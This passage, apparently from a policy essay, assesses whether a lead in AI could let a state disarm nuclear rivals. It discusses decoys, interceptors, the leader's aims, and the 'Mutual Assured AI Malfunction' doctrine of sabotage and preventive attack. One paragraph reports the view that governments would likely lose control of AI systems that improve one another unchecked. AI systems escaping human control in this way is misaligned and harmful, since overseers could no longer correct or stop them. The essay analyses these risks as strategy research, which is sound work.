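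Decoys matter to Pimpale's argument because they can be much cheaper than the systems that find and destroy real weapons. A state that is behind in AI may be able to confuse an expensive sensor network for less than it would cost to build one. Pimpale expects the lagging state to build more silos, submarines and launchers, and thinks it may pay more for each one than the leader pays to defeat it. That cost disadvantage is plausible for silos, which stay in known places, but less so for decoys and moving weapons. A leader that was very far ahead in AI might learn to tell decoys from real weapons, but it would have to be nearly certain that it could do so before it attacked.

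An attacker could not get that certainty from tests. It could try out an interceptor or a sensor, but not rehearse the whole strike against the real enemy, which might change its procedures the following week. Simulations would help, but they would rely on guesses about what the enemy was trying to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the American missile defence programme of the 1980s never produced a reliable shield despite heavy investment.

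Production could also delay an attacker for years. Pimpale describes a defence with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Even if AI finished the designs in months, someone would have to build, launch and replace the interceptors while the rival watched and added to its own forces. Pimpale's forecast does not depend on better robots, so it assumes that ordinary factories and launch sites could produce and launch them quickly enough.

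Weisiger concludes that a rational leader would almost never attempt a disarming strike. He assumes that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Pimpale's forecast challenges both assumptions, so Weisiger's conclusion doesn't refute it. But Pimpale has shown mainly that some costs could fall, and a disarming strike needs every part to work at once. A quick defeat of a large nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, even with a substantial lead in AI. Countries with small arsenals and few submarines would be in more danger, since the attacker would have fewer weapons to find and need fewer interceptors.

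### The leader's aims

A country with a decisive advantage would not have to use it for conquest. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead and then offer China and other rivals a deal. The rivals would accept limits on the spread of advanced AI in return for a share of its benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. Other versions of the dominance doctrine are harsher. Amadori and colleagues describe one in which the leading country uses threats or force to stop every other AI programme.

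The historical cases suggest that a stronger power's limited aims can save a weaker one, as Britain's helped to save the Qing in 1842. But a nuclear-armed state could not be sure that a rival's promise to keep its aims limited, made before the rival gained its advantage in AI, would hold afterwards.

The country leading in AI might also struggle to get what it wanted. Weisiger points out that the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq, where a lack of military strength was not the main problem. Nuclear powers have often had trouble getting their way in disputes with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Pimpale, however, thinks the ability to win almost any war would give a country enormous leverage even if it never fought one. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 offers little evidence either way.

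All these plans assume that the leader can control its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government would be highly likely to lose control if it let AI systems improve one another at full speed. A leader that took this risk seriously might slow down and lose part of its lead.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expects to fall far behind may act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already discourages a race for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They say any country that tried to build a dominant AI would have to expect rivals to spy on the project, sabotage it secretly, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They doubt that building underground would protect the project, since it could take three to five times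 as long as building an ordinary data centre and would still leave the project open to insiders and hackers.

A lagging state's incentive to attack depends on how it expects AI to develop. According to Pruet and colleagues, if more computing power brings only gradual benefits, the lagging state has more to lose from starting a conflict than from staying somewhat behind. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, waiting might seem more dangerous than attacking. Weisiger thinks a small lead would not suddenly become decisive, so preventive war is unlikely unless leaders accept the strongest claims about AI. But those claims appear in widely read essays, and leaders cannot easily check them.

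MAIM also requires rivals to know when to act, which is difficult with poor warning. A country might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage would also have to come early. Pimpale notes that disrupting later training will not take away a sufficiently capable AI that the leader has already trained. Open attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war, possibly between two nuclear-armed states. Rehman adds that private companies do much of the work on their own networks, and that the United States has not said which of them it would defend as it would a military base.

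Nuclear rivals might also respond without attacking anything. Pimpale expects that a state afraid of losing its deterrent will build more weapons and plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Both steps make a disarming strike harder, but the second leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

An agreement could reduce these dangers by limiting interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale thinks the leader would have little reason to sign, because arms control has worked only when both sides gave up something similar. The threat of sabotage might give it one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could demand inspections in return for not sabotaging data centres, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a project follows the rules. A leader that feared losing its data centres might prefer inspections, but only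 if it believed its rivals could find and damage them.
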